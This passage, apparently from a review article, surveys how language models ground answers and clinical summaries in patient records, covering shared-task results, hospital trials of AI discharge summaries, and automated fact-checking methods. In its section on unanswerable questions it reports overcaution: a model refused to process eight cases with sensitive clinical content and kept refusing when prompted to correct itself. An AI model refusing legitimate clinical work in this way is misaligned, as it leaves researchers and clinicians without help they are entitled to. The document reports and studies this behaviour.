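Strict scores also depend on the distinction between essential and supplementary evidence, on which reviewers disagreed. Clinicians kept 77% of the first set of labels, and a second reviewer kept 85% of the clinicians' labels. In both rounds, the most common change was from essential to supplementary.

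Twenty-nine teams took part in 2025, and a team called LAMAR had the best strict F1, at 58.8%. The overall ranking averaged strict F1 with the answer's similarity to a reference text. At first the reference was the question plus the essential sentences of the note, and a team called DMIS Lab came first. When the organisers revised the labels and used the clinicians' answers as the reference, DMIS Lab fell to 19th of the 24 ranked teams. Its strict F1 fell only from 58.6% to 52.8%, but its similarity score fell from 48.8% to 15.4%, which shows that an answer can closely resemble the note without resembling what a clinician would write to a patient.

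The organisers split the 2026 task into four subtasks. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, list the leading results.

| Subtask | What the system produces | Main measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question interpretation | The patient's question in at most 15 words | Similarity to the clinician's version | 31.2 |
| Evidence identification | The smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer | Strict F1 | 63.7 |
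| Answer generation | An answer of at most 75 words | Average of six text measures, mostly similarity to the clinician's answer | 36.3 |
| Evidence alignment | Links from each sentence of the clinician's answer to the note | F1 for the links | 81.5 |

The two similarity scores are useful for ranking systems but aren't percentages of correct answers. The evidence scores are easier to interpret. Majeedi's team won evidence identification with a system that missed about a third of the essential sentences. About 40% of the sentences it chose were not essential, and about 22% were irrelevant.

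The higher score for alignment suggests that finding support for a finished answer is easier than deciding what evidence an unanswered question needs, although the test sets differed (147 cases for alignment and 47 for the other subtasks). Even the winning alignment system missed about a quarter of the links, and 12% of the links it made were wrong.

### What human reviewers found

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, had medical students rate 2,800 answers from 28 systems, most of them entries in the 2025 task. Three students independently judged whether each answer addressed the question, whether it used evidence from the note and whether it used general medical knowledge.

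The answer fully addressed the question in 45.5% of the judgements and partly addressed it in another 31.4%. It used the evidence in 82.6% and used none in 10.0%, and in the other 7.3% at least one statement contradicted the note. The answer included no general knowledge in 68.9% of the judgements, appropriate general knowledge in 27.3%, and contradictory or incorrect general knowledge in 3.8%.

The 82.6% includes every answer with at least one statement that the note supported, even if other statements were invented. The criterion for general knowledge doesn't count ungrounded statements either. When Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the systems, they gave a point for appropriate general knowledge and nothing for its absence. This is reasonable for patients, who often need background, but it rewards some of the additions that a grounding check would flag.

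One of the top-rated answers included a true statement that its cited evidence did not support. A woman had developed pneumonia after a head injury, and her child asked why she had received antibiotics. The answer gave the right reason and added that untreated pneumonia could lead to complications. For this, it cited the sentence about the chest X-ray, which does not mention complications.

The share of answers that the note refutes is also uncertain. It is 3.6% if two of the three students must agree and 14.0% under a statistical method that estimates how reliable each student is. Agreement on the use of evidence was low, with a kappa of 0.22.

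Systems with better citation scores tended to use evidence better, but the relationship was modest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.33 to 0.39 between citation F1 and evidence use. It was 0.55 to 0.66 for SARI, a measure of overlap between the answer's text and the note. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that the relationship with citation F1 is modest because most systems choose their citations in a separate step, so F1 mostly reflects that step rather than how the answer uses the evidence. They warn against treating a high citation score as proof that an answer uses its evidence well.

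### Evidence first, answer first or copied sentences

Soni and Demner-Fushman tested different orders with the same models and cases, and got the best evidence scores when the models wrote the answer first and added citations afterwards. Twenty of the 24 teams that described their 2025 systems instead selected the evidence before writing the answer. That order seems safer because a model that sees only relevant sentences has less material to misuse.

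The table lists these tests alongside several competition entries. The 2025 results all use the same 100 cases and final labels, while the 2026 results use 47 other cases.

| Design | Year | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations together (Llama 4) | 2025 | 62.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Answer first (Llama 4) | 2025 | 56.9% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Evidence first, by similarity to the question (Llama 4) | 2025 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
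| Evidence first, by a language model (LAMAR) | 2025 | 49.6% | 72.0% | 58.8% |
| Templates filled with copied sentences (KR Labs) | 2025 | 34.3% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Evidence first, by a language model (Majeedi and colleagues) | 2026 | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% |
| Answer first (Arvan and colleagues) | 2026 | 59.3% | 67.0% | 62.9% |

Selecting evidence before answering did badly in Soni and Demner-Fushman's test because a program picked the sentences closest in meaning to the question, and the model never saw the rest. A sentence about low oxygen and a chest X-ray may explain why a patient needed antibiotics without looking much like the question. LAMAR instead used a language model to select the sentences, and its F1 was higher than that of any of the answer-first runs.

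The 2026 results are even closer. Majeedi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the sentences five times and kept those it chose at least three times. Arvan and colleagues first had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 write candidate answers with citations. The model then went through the note and marked a sentence as essential only if the candidates would lose their support without it. Arvan and colleagues argue that judging which sentences an answer relied on is easier than judging relevance in the abstract. However, a mistaken candidate could lead the model to look for evidence that fits the mistake.

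The two systems finished 0.8 points apart, a small difference on 47 cases. Arvan and colleagues gained 3.2 points over their best single submission just by taking a majority vote of seven runs. Selecting the evidence carefully seems to matter more than whether a system does so before or after it writes the answer.

Copying sentences from the note word for word is the most direct way to prevent invented content. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system in which one component picks relevant sentences, a language model writes a short template to suit the question, and a program inserts the sentences into it unchanged. This guarantees that every inserted sentence is in the note and that its citation points to the right place.

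But the sentence may not be relevant. For the man with the ruptured aorta, the question was why surgeons had performed an emergency repair. The system wrote "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and listed three sentences from the note. The third, which describes his wound healing well, is accurate in the note but is wrongly presented here as a reason for the earlier operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the model can introduce errors when it writes the template.

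Copying doesn't ensure completeness either. The system found about two-thirds of the essential sentences, but only about a third of the sentences it cited were essential. Its overall score under the final labels was 38.6%, against 38.1% for the organisers' simple Llama 3.3 prompt. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tested a program that copied the sentences most similar to the question, without using a language model to write the answer. Its strict F1 was 46.2%, slightly higher than the templates' score.

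Copied text is often too long and too technical. When an answer exceeded 75 words, a model had to shorten it, so the final answer was no longer a pure copy. A patient's relatives may also understand little of "a 34-mm Dacron tube graft using deep hypothermic circulatory arrest". Generated answers can be hard to read too. Those of Arvan and colleagues were about as long as the clinicians' answers but required a US reading level of grade 13.9, compared with 10.7 for the clinicians' answers.

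### When the note has no answer

EHRNote-ChatQA and ArchEHR-QA don't test whether a model abstains when it should, because their developers chose questions that the notes could answer. But in the ArchEHR-QA tests, models' answers sometimes wrongly described information as missing. One answer about the woman with pneumonia began by stating that there was "no information available" on why she needed antibiotics. In another case, the answer stated that the note gave no order for taking the medicines, although the note included a dexamethasone taper, a schedule of decreasing steroid doses.

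Some needless refusals are unrelated to whether the note answers the question. In experiments by Arvan and colleagues, the model refused to process eight cases with sensitive clinical content, and prompting it to correct its response didn't help. Generating several candidate answers helped somewhat, since one attempt could succeed when another ended in a refusal.

In Sinha and McDonald's radiology test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made both kinds of error, answering 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and declining 12.8% of the answerable ones.

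The effect of these error rates depends on how many questions the report can't answer. If 26.7% have no answer, as in RadQA, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates would answer about 670 of 1,000 questions, and about 31 of those answers (5%) would have no basis in the report. It would decline the other 330, although the report would contain the answer to about 94 of them (28%). If half of the questions had no answer, as may be true of those clinicians ask when taking over a patient's care, about 12% of the model's answers would have no basis in the report.

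A smaller test used teaching cases instead of patients' notes. In *Education Research*, a model turned published case reports into scripts, and trainee doctors then asked it 210 questions about them. It declined to answer 28, and the study counts 24 of these refusals as correct. The other four concerned test results that were in the original reports but that the model had left out of the scripts. Because the model was answering from the scripts, those refusals were correct too.

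The model also added content of its own in 26 answers. The reviewers found all of it medically plausible and counted 206 of the 210 responses (98.1%) as appropriate. Only 184 responses (87.6%) were sound by the standard of grounding: 156 answers taken from the script and 28 refusals. If the script lacked the answer in all 26 cases, the model made something up for nearly half of the 54 questions it should have declined. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a similar study, also treats an invented answer as a problem only if it doesn't fit the case medically. That works for a fictional patient, but an invented blood result could affect a real patient's treatment even if it is plausible.

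A model may also report that a sign is absent when the note doesn't mention it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of clinics in Nairobi, describes a response that reported no signs of dehydration when the note didn't record the patient's hydration. This is an added fact, although the study groups it with contradictions. It is risky because a clinician may conclude that someone has examined the patient for dehydration.

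Tests on structured databases show how hard it is to reduce both kinds of error together. Lee, Chay and Choi (2025), in *SCARE*, tested ways of checking questions about hospital records stored in tables, along with the database queries that other models had written to answer them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash first decided whether a question was answerable and only then checked the query, it identified 93.0% of the unanswerable questions. But it let through only 81.3% of the answerable questions that already had a correct query. When it did everything in one pass, it let through 99.5% of those but identified only 70.7% of the unanswerable ones. (It didn't answer all the rest, since it often labelled them ambiguous instead.)

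Giving the one-pass version the first method's verdict and reasoning worked better than either method alone. The combination identified 86.6% of unanswerable questions and let through 97.6% of answerable ones. These rates don't carry over directly to notes, because a program can check a database's fixed list of columns to see whether it stores a type of information, whereas a model has to read a note to find out. But the hardest cases are similar. In one pass, Gemini recognised 98% of small talk as unanswerable, but only 54% to 60% of questions about information that the database had no column for.

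## Unsupported statements in summaries

A model that answers a question can reply that the notes don't contain the answer. A summary has no equally obvious place to note missing information, because nobody has asked a question and readers expect a complete document with a diagnosis, a plan and a follow-up appointment, even when the notes lack one of them.

### How summarising adds content

When the notes contain nothing for a standard heading in a clinical document, a model often fills it in by predicting what such documents usually contain. For example, a discharge summary usually ends with where the patient should go next and which symptoms should bring them back to hospital, and a model often writes this advice even when the notes don't include it.

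In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 turn emergency doctors' notes into discharge summaries. Their prompt included the line "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." GPT-4 still listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology for a patient whose note mentioned neither. In their comments, reviewers described 48 ungrounded statements in GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits, 27 of them about follow-up, medicines to continue or reasons to return.

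Some of those 27 are harmless, such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed. The two specialist appointments could cause harm, because the patient may wait for a call that never comes.

GPT-4 also filled in missing words, such as "headache", where de-identification had blanked out parts of the emergency notes. It did this in 15 of the 48 cases. Das and colleagues print a sample summary with specific additions. The hospital's report describes a diabetic patient's blood sugar as slightly elevated and suggests a higher dose of metformin, without a number for either. The summary for the patient gives a blood sugar of 220 and a dose of 1000 mg. It also mentions an ultrasound of the heart and an assisted living facility, neither of which appears in the report.

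Other additions are inferences. One emergency note had no final diagnosis, but GPT-4 wrote that the problem was "likely due to cyst or surgery". In another case, it presented the interim plan, which was to wait for blood tests and a psychiatric opinion, as the final one. The note's conclusion was that the patient could safely go home. Incorrect reasoning was also the most common problem in an earlier test of Llama-3 by the company Mendel. TechTarget reports 26 cases of it in the model's summaries of patient records, compared with 18 inconsistencies about medical events and one about chronology.

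A model may also have to calculate a value that the record doesn't contain. Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, print the data for one surgical patient, with dates shifted to protect his identity. He was born on 30 July 1985 and entered hospital on 12 October 2045. His age isn't in the data, but it follows from the two dates, so "60-year-old" is grounded and any other age contradicts the record. Subtracting the birth year from the admission year gives the right age here, but the result would be one year too high if he had been admitted before his birthday that year.

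When the notes cover several visits, a summary can also assign events to the wrong visit, even if every detail in it appears in the notes. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked GPT-4o to summarize in one sentence why a patient had come in, using notes from the last hospital stay. At first, it often attributed earlier events to the current visit.

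### The audit of 100 emergency visits

Williams and colleagues provide the clearest count of these faults. They randomly selected 100 visits from about 202,000 at one San Francisco hospital between 2012 and 2023, all by adults who went home afterwards. GPT-4 summarized the note from each visit. The typical note had about 800 words, and the typical summary had 235. Two emergency medicine residents independently compared each summary with its note, then resolved their disagreements.

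They called a statement a hallucination if the note didn't contain the correct value, and an inaccuracy if the statement contradicted the note or was otherwise not factual. These categories match "ungrounded" and "contradicted" fairly closely.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded statement | 42% | 64% |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Relevant omission | 47% | 50% |
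| *No error of any kind* | *33%* | *10%* |

GPT-4, the stronger model, made far fewer inaccurate statements and somewhat fewer ungrounded ones, but it left out relevant information almost as often as the weaker one. Ungrounded statements were most common in the plan and in a catch-all section for other events. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries lacked something relevant. This is probably because an examination contains many findings that a summary can drop, while a plan may contain less than the reader expects.

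The 42% is partly due to de-identification. Without the 15 statements that filled the blanks it left, between 27 and 33 of the 100 summaries would still contain something ungrounded. The exact number depends on how many of those 15 were in summaries that also had another ungrounded statement.

A senior emergency physician then rated how much harm each of GPT-4's errors could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Ungrounded statements averaged 0.42, omissions 0.67 and inaccuracies 0.70. Only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement. The third was an ungrounded statement, which had the highest score, 6. GPT-4 had filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine.

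The worst made-up statement in the audit came from a blank that real notes wouldn't have. That is mildly reassuring, but only one physician estimated what might happen, and 48 statements are too few to show how often rare and dangerous ones occur.

### Why 1.47% and 42% can both be right

Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences that models had written in notes of medical consultations. They classed 1.47% of the sentences as hallucinated and found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the consultations' content.

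These figures are much lower than 42% and 47%, but the 42% counts summaries with any ungrounded statement, while the 1.47% counts individual sentences. That rate amounts to an average of 0.44 ungrounded sentences per 30-sentence note, close to the average of 0.48 ungrounded statements in each of GPT-4's emergency summaries.

The close match is partly luck. The models and source documents differed, and the consultation notes were probably longer than the emergency summaries. The 1.47% also pools 18 combinations of prompts and methods, some worse than others, so it isn't the error rate of any one system. Still, the two results could both be correct.

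The two studies differ on severity. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinated sentences as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with about 17% of the omissions. In the emergency audit, ungrounded statements had the lowest average harm of the three kinds of error. The most likely explanation is that many of the emergency additions were routine advice to come back if symptoms got worse, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

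### Tools inside hospital record systems

Hospitals have since connected models newer than the 2023 version of GPT-4 directly to their record systems, and four studies from 2026 evaluate the results. None of the studies reports what share of summaries contains an ungrounded statement, and the figures they do report are easy to misread.

#### Groningen

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool from Epic, a large vendor of hospital record systems, at a Dutch academic hospital. The tool used GPT-4o with a prompt that discouraged unsupported inferences. For 292 patients from 16 departments, two clinicians compared the tool's account of the hospital stay with the doctor's, without knowing which was which.

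The doctors' and the model's summaries both had a median correctness score of 5 out of 5. The doctors' summaries were more complete and the model's were more concise, and their total scores were equal. Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers identified no hallucinated information.

But the reviewers couldn't see the patients' records. They could notice an implausible statement or a conflict between the two versions, but a plausible invented dose would have looked like any other dose. They also didn't score hallucination separately and could report it only in free-text comments. If they had checked all 292 summaries against the records and found no ungrounded statements, the share of summaries containing one would probably be below about 1%, but the result doesn't support that limit because they didn't have the records.

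Mehri and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a family doctor who receives a discharge summary often can't see the hospital record either. That is a good reason to ask how the summary reads to such a doctor, but an invented detail would also matter more when the reader can't check the record.

The reviewers trusted the model's summaries less than the doctors'. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and both rejected nine of the model's and none of the doctors'. Missing content explains some of this difference, since 20 of the model's summaries scored 2 or lower for completeness. Mehri and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also have recognised the style of a language model.

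#### Mount Sinai

The reported 12% hallucination rate comes from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a group of hospitals in New York. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the figures. The preprint evaluated IP Insights, another Epic tool, on 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

The unit behind that headline is a single fact, not time or a whole summary. A program split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 such units and flagged 11.79% of them. That averages about 60 units per summary, about seven of them flagged. If the flags were spread at all evenly, nearly every summary would contain at least one, so the share of summaries with a flag would be much higher than 12%.

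The program itself makes mistakes. Its developers built it using 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, or all but nine. If it is wrong on 3% of units in general, the true rate could be from 8.7%, if all its mistakes are false alarms, to 14.8%, if they are all misses. The real uncertainty is wider because the test covered only five summaries.

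Yesil Science calls the flagged units fabricated. The figures do not support so strong a word, because an automated check may also flag a reasonable inference or a correct statement whose evidence it failed to find.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, so the share of facts it missed must be smaller than the 94% of the patient's history that Yesil Science says it ignores. A more troubling result is that when clinicians or researchers generated a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so anyone who regenerates a summary they have already checked needs to check the new version too.

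#### London

In November 2026, Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published a comparison of discharge summaries from five London hospitals in *JAMA Network Open*. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* says the study covered 1,294 hospital stays, half with the clinician's original summary and half with one by GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged them without knowing which ones the model had written. They would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

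The doctors also rated the potential harm from missing or incorrect information. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of the model's summaries scored 3 or higher, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the section on plans and requested actions, the shares were 26.8% for the model and 51.5% for the clinicians.

These scores combine omissions with errors, so they can't show how often the model invented something. Imperial acknowledges that its summaries sometimes contained incorrect information but gives no rate. The share of summaries that doctors would sign can't replace that rate. If 92% were fit to sign and 26% scored 3 or higher for harm, at least 18% were fit to sign despite scoring 3 or higher. A doctor may reasonably count a wrong dose as a minor change because correcting it takes a few seconds.

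The patients were also fairly simple cases, with a median age of 46 and a median stay of three days. The result may not hold for someone who spent six weeks in intensive care.

#### Stanford

The other three studies assessed finished text. Stanford University (2026) describes MedAgentBrief, a tool that its researchers built and used on a working 24-bed unit. It emailed drafts overnight to 11 hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. According to epocrates, the pilot lasted ten weeks. It covered 384 discharges, and the doctors used the model's text in 57% of them. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that the feedback mentioned some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations.

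These reviewers had an advantage over those in Groningen because they were treating the patients. A doctor who has just examined a patient will notice if the summary mentions an operation that never took place, but may miss a true statement that isn't in the notes. This feedback is therefore a better measure of whether statements are false than of whether the notes support them. It also covers only about a quarter of the discharges.

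### Comparison with clinicians' own summaries

Physicians also include unsupported statements in their summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by physicians with those generated by a language model for 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. The model's summaries contained more errors overall, mainly omissions and inaccuracies. But physicians' summaries were "just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors", according to a passage from the paper quoted in the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

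The paper suggests that the unsupported statements came either from undocumented knowledge or from misremembering the stay. A reviewer who has only the notes can't tell which.

The same difficulty affects Golchini and colleagues' study of emergency patients. Physicians rated GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries at 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the original doctors' summaries at 3.40. They judged both against a packet of notes from the patient's previous hospital stay, plus the patient's age, sex and current complaint. GPT-4o had worked from that packet, while the doctors had met the patient. If a doctor wrote that the chest pain began that morning while climbing stairs, the statement would probably be right, but nothing in the packet would support it.

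Golchini and colleagues knew about this bias and removed 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence described a different complaint from the one the model had received. That deals with the most obvious mismatches, but not with details like the stairs. Only one reviewer judged each case. Overall, reviewers preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties, a narrower gap than in the accuracy scores.

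The table sets these results beside those from the Spanish rehabilitation reports. Its second column shows what the reviewers could check the text against.

| Study | Checked against | Measure | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | Nothing but the other version | Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| London hospitals | Full patient record | Fit to sign with at most minor changes | 92% | 70% |
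| Golchini and colleagues | Notes from an earlier stay | Accuracy out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues | Progress notes | Unsupported phrases | 1.4–11.1% | 22.6% |

Clinicians did better than the models only where reviewers had no record to check. Doctors' summaries may contain many undocumented statements that read well, which would explain this result. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation, and the San Francisco comparison, where the model made more errors overall, doesn't fully fit it.

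*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), a study at the New York hospital group NYU Langone, examined drafts instead of finished summaries. Resident physicians edited accounts of hospital stays written by a model and by other physicians until the accounts were complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented details. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the model's drafts needed less editing, but reviewers flagged more inaccuracies in them. A single quality score would hide that a draft can be better written but less accurate.

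Doctors and models add statements that are not in the record at similar rates, but the two kinds of addition are not equivalent. A doctor's undocumented statement usually has a source, even if nobody else can see it. A colleague can phone the doctor and ask about it, but has no one to ask about a statement the model added.

### What models learn from doctors' summaries

Doctors' undocumented statements become a bigger problem when researchers train a model on the summaries. Training adjusts the model to make the wording of the doctor's summary more likely given the patient's notes.

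Suppose a training summary includes a cardiology appointment in two weeks, but the notes mention no appointment. The model can't predict the appointment from the notes, so it can only improve its prediction by learning that summaries for heart patients often mention a cardiologist and a week or two. Training therefore rewards the model for guessing specific details that are missing from the notes. The model will then write such appointments for new patients, including those who don't have one.

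Discharge summaries often include information that isn't in the records of the hospital stay. In 2022, Ando, Okumura and colleagues traced the sources of the information in Japanese discharge summaries and found that 39% of it came from outside those records. Of that outside information, 43% came from the patient's earlier records and 18% from referral documents. Another 11%, or about 4% of all the information in the summaries, came from no document, and the researchers suggest that it came from the doctor's memory or reasoning.

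The shares matter because they have different remedies. A developer can ground statements drawn from the earlier records and the referral letter by giving the model those documents, but no one can do the same for statements that came from the doctor's memory.

Ganzinger and colleagues found an even larger gap at a German pancreatic surgery centre. They compared ten doctors' summaries with the structured data that they planned to give a model, and only 54% of the text in the two main sections had a counterpart in the data. This is a rough measure based on character counts, and the other 46% includes differences of style as well as facts missing from the data. The data were also extracted by hand from the charts, which probably contained some of the missing facts. Even so, a model trained to reproduce those summaries from those data would often have to guess during training.

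Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether removing unsupported statements from training data reduces hallucinations. Annotators marked these statements in doctors' summaries for patients, and the researchers then trained Llama 2 on a cleaned set. The model's hallucinations fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, and its summaries kept the relevant information. Replacing the few example summaries in GPT-4's prompt with cleaned ones, without retraining the model, reduced its hallucinations by a similar proportion, from 0.70 to 0.40 per summary.

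A reduction of about 40% is large for such a small amount of editing. But more than half of the unsupported statements remained, so doctors' habits in the training text can't be the only cause. The models are old now, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The GPT-4 result is the more relevant one today because most hospital tools prompt a general model instead of training one on local summaries. If the examples in a prompt contain unsupported statements, even a few can lead the model to produce them too. Newer reference texts also contain such statements, as the review of ACI-Bench's expert notes showed. Developers who take examples from these collections should first check them against their sources.

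### What changing the prompt achieves

The simplest change is to tell the model in the prompt not to add information. Williams and colleagues did this, and 42% of GPT-4's summaries still contained an addition. They didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so it may have reduced additions without eliminating them.

A more specific instruction gives the model something to write when information is missing. Ganzinger and colleagues told their model that it could use the word MISSING as a placeholder, and recorded no improvement. But they tried each prompt on a single patient, and they measured improvement mainly by how closely the result resembled the doctor's own summary, which doesn't contain the word MISSING. If about half of the doctor's text has no counterpart in the data, a model can match it more closely by guessing well than by marking a gap. Their result is therefore weak evidence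 about whether placeholders reduce invention.

Examples in the prompt can correct a particular fault. Golchini and colleagues used them to address the confusion between old and current events. For each new patient, a program found the three most similar cases and added the doctors' sentences for those cases to the prompt. Golchini and colleagues don't report how often the confusion occurred before or after the change. The method also relies on sentences by doctors who had met the patients, and Hegselmann and colleagues found it worthwhile to clean examples of this kind.

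The London team's earlier project shows how easily people can attribute an improvement to a prompt when it has another cause. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), four junior doctors judged GPT-4's summaries of real hospital stays and helped revise the prompt. The doctors refused to sign 20 of 43 summaries (47%) in the first round and 7 of 39 (18%) in the second.

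Between the rounds, however, Carenzo and colleagues added a third answer, "yes, with minor changes", to the original yes and no, as they point out themselves. The share of summaries that the doctors would sign without changes rose only from 53% to 54%. Most of the apparent gain could come from summaries that got a "no" in the first round because the doctors had no milder answer to choose.

The new prompt may have helped a little more than the change from 53% to 54% shows. Each doctor picked their best first-round summary as an example for the new prompt, so the second round left out four of the strongest cases. If the doctors would have signed all four, the comparable first-round figure is 19 of 39, or 49%, and the rise to 54% is two summaries. On nine new cases, the doctors rated seven summaries accurate and refused to sign one, but nine cases are too few to distinguish a good prompt from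 an average one.

Asgari and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to reduce these errors, with clinicians annotating the output of each of the 18 combinations they tested. By revising the prompts and the steps around them, they brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by clinicians. Those studies used different patients and definitions, so the comparison with humans is only rough. The comparison among their own versions is more reliable because clinicians labelled the same kinds of error each time. This labelling is expensive, and a hospital that changes its prompt or model would have to repeat it to know whether the error rate had changed.

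## Checking text against the record before it is used

Models still produce some ungrounded text even with better prompts and cleaner examples, so developers often check the output before anyone uses it. They can then discard a faulty question–answer pair, send a summary back to the model for correction, or mark a sentence for a clinician to review. Every check misses some faults and flags some text that is fine.

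### Asking the question a second time

Round-trip checking tests a question–answer pair by having a model answer the question again from the source document, without access to the original answer. A program or a model judge then compares the two answers. If the answers agree, the pair stays in the dataset.

In the made-up furosemide example, one generated answer was to weigh yourself once a week, when the instruction was every day. Generating the answer again will probably give "every day", and the mismatch exposes the error. Comparing the two answers can also expose an omission, because the second may include a drug that the first left out.

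The check is less reliable for the invented dose of 40 mg. This is a common dose of furosemide, so a model that supplied it once may well supply it again instead of replying that the instruction contains no dose. The question about how furosemide removes fluid is even more likely to pass, because most models can answer it correctly without the document, and two matching answers may both come from general knowledge.

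The second attempt is more useful if the prompt allows the model to decline to answer and requires it to quote the passage it based its answer on. Using a different model also helps, unless both models make the same assumption.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives an idea of how often a model repeats its errors. Llama 3.1 70B answered 1,664 questions about patients, each in two wordings with the same meaning. An automated grader marked 78 of the answers to the first wording as incorrect. Only 38 pairs had one right answer and one wrong one, so the model also got the other wording wrong in at least 40 of the 78 cases. Comparing the answers would catch those 40 only if the two wrong answers differed from each other. A round trip usually repeats the question word for word, so the model is even less likely to change its answer.

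Round-trip checks can also reject good question-answer pairs. A question may have several good answers, as in BRIE, and a strict comparison would discard the pair if the second attempt gave a different good answer. This filtering favours questions with short, fixed answers, such as a dose or a date, over questions that require a summary of several notes.

### Splitting text into claims

Summary checkers work on statements because a summary has no question to repeat. They usually split the summary into single claims, find relevant passages in the record, and test whether those passages entail each claim.

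Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, tested the splitting and the entailment judgement on 2,168 notes from three hospital systems. The notes were discharge summaries, nursing notes, progress notes and procedure notes. Four models split the notes into lists of facts. The researchers paired each fact with its note, to test whether the note entailed it, and each sentence of the note with the list of facts, to test whether the list covered it. This produced 987,266 pairs, all of which GPT-4o labelled, and two scores for each list:

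fact precision = facts that the note entails / all facts in the list

fact recall = sentences that the list entails / all sentences in the note

GPT-4o's lists of facts from discharge summaries had an average precision of 97.0% and an average recall of 79.0%, so nearly all the facts were correct but the lists were incomplete. Clinicians who reviewed a small sample agreed, and found that only one list in 20 contained everything in the note. Some lists from long notes had more than 200 facts and still left things out.

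The number and accuracy of the facts varied widely between models. On discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, while the small model Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. In the sample that clinicians reviewed, they judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, but only 45% of Llama's.

A checker never tests a claim that the splitter leaves out. If a summary contains an invented dose and the splitter drops the dose, the summary passes. Some systems also split the source notes. If the splitter drops a dose from the notes, the checker may flag a correct dose in the summary as ungrounded.

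Splitting can also remove context. About 12% of GPT-4o's facts didn't make sense on their own, such as "It is left sided" with no indication of what "it" is. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), which used general text such as biographies, only 13 of 410 claims (3.2%) had this problem and one misstated its source. Clinical shorthand may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and reviewers.

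### Testing whether the record entails a claim

The *FACTEHR* annotators passed a claim only if the reference text supported every part of it. One of their examples is a report that fluid around the left lung has increased since the last scan. This entails that there is fluid on the left side, but not that a CT scan showed the increase, because the report doesn't mention CT.

Clinicians labelled 1,036 of the pairs to test GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o passed 96.1% of the pairs they considered entailed but flagged only 64.7% of the others, so it missed about a third of the unsupported pairs. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 86.7%, because about 70% of the pairs were entailed. Some of the unsupported pairs matched a sentence from a real note with an incomplete list of facts, so the miss rate for invented statements could be higher or lower than a third.

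The judge's instructions also determine what counts as support. The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) forbids the judge to use outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the reference doesn't mention is "not addressed". The prompt also treats certainty as part of the claim. If the reference mentions possible pneumonia and the claim says the patient has pneumonia, the judge must label the claim contradicted. This is a sensible safeguard, since turning a suspicion into a diagnosis can change a patient's treatment. But the contradiction rate then includes differences in hedging, which other studies may count as partial support.

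Checking a statement that something is absent requires a different search. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts possible signs of bowel cancer from clinical notes. Before it accepts that a patient doesn't have a symptom, it searches the note for text that suggests they do. This can catch a false statement that a patient has no rectal bleeding. It would probably not catch the kind of error seen in Nairobi, where a model reported no signs of dehydration although the note didn't mention hydration, because the search would find nothing to contradict the model.

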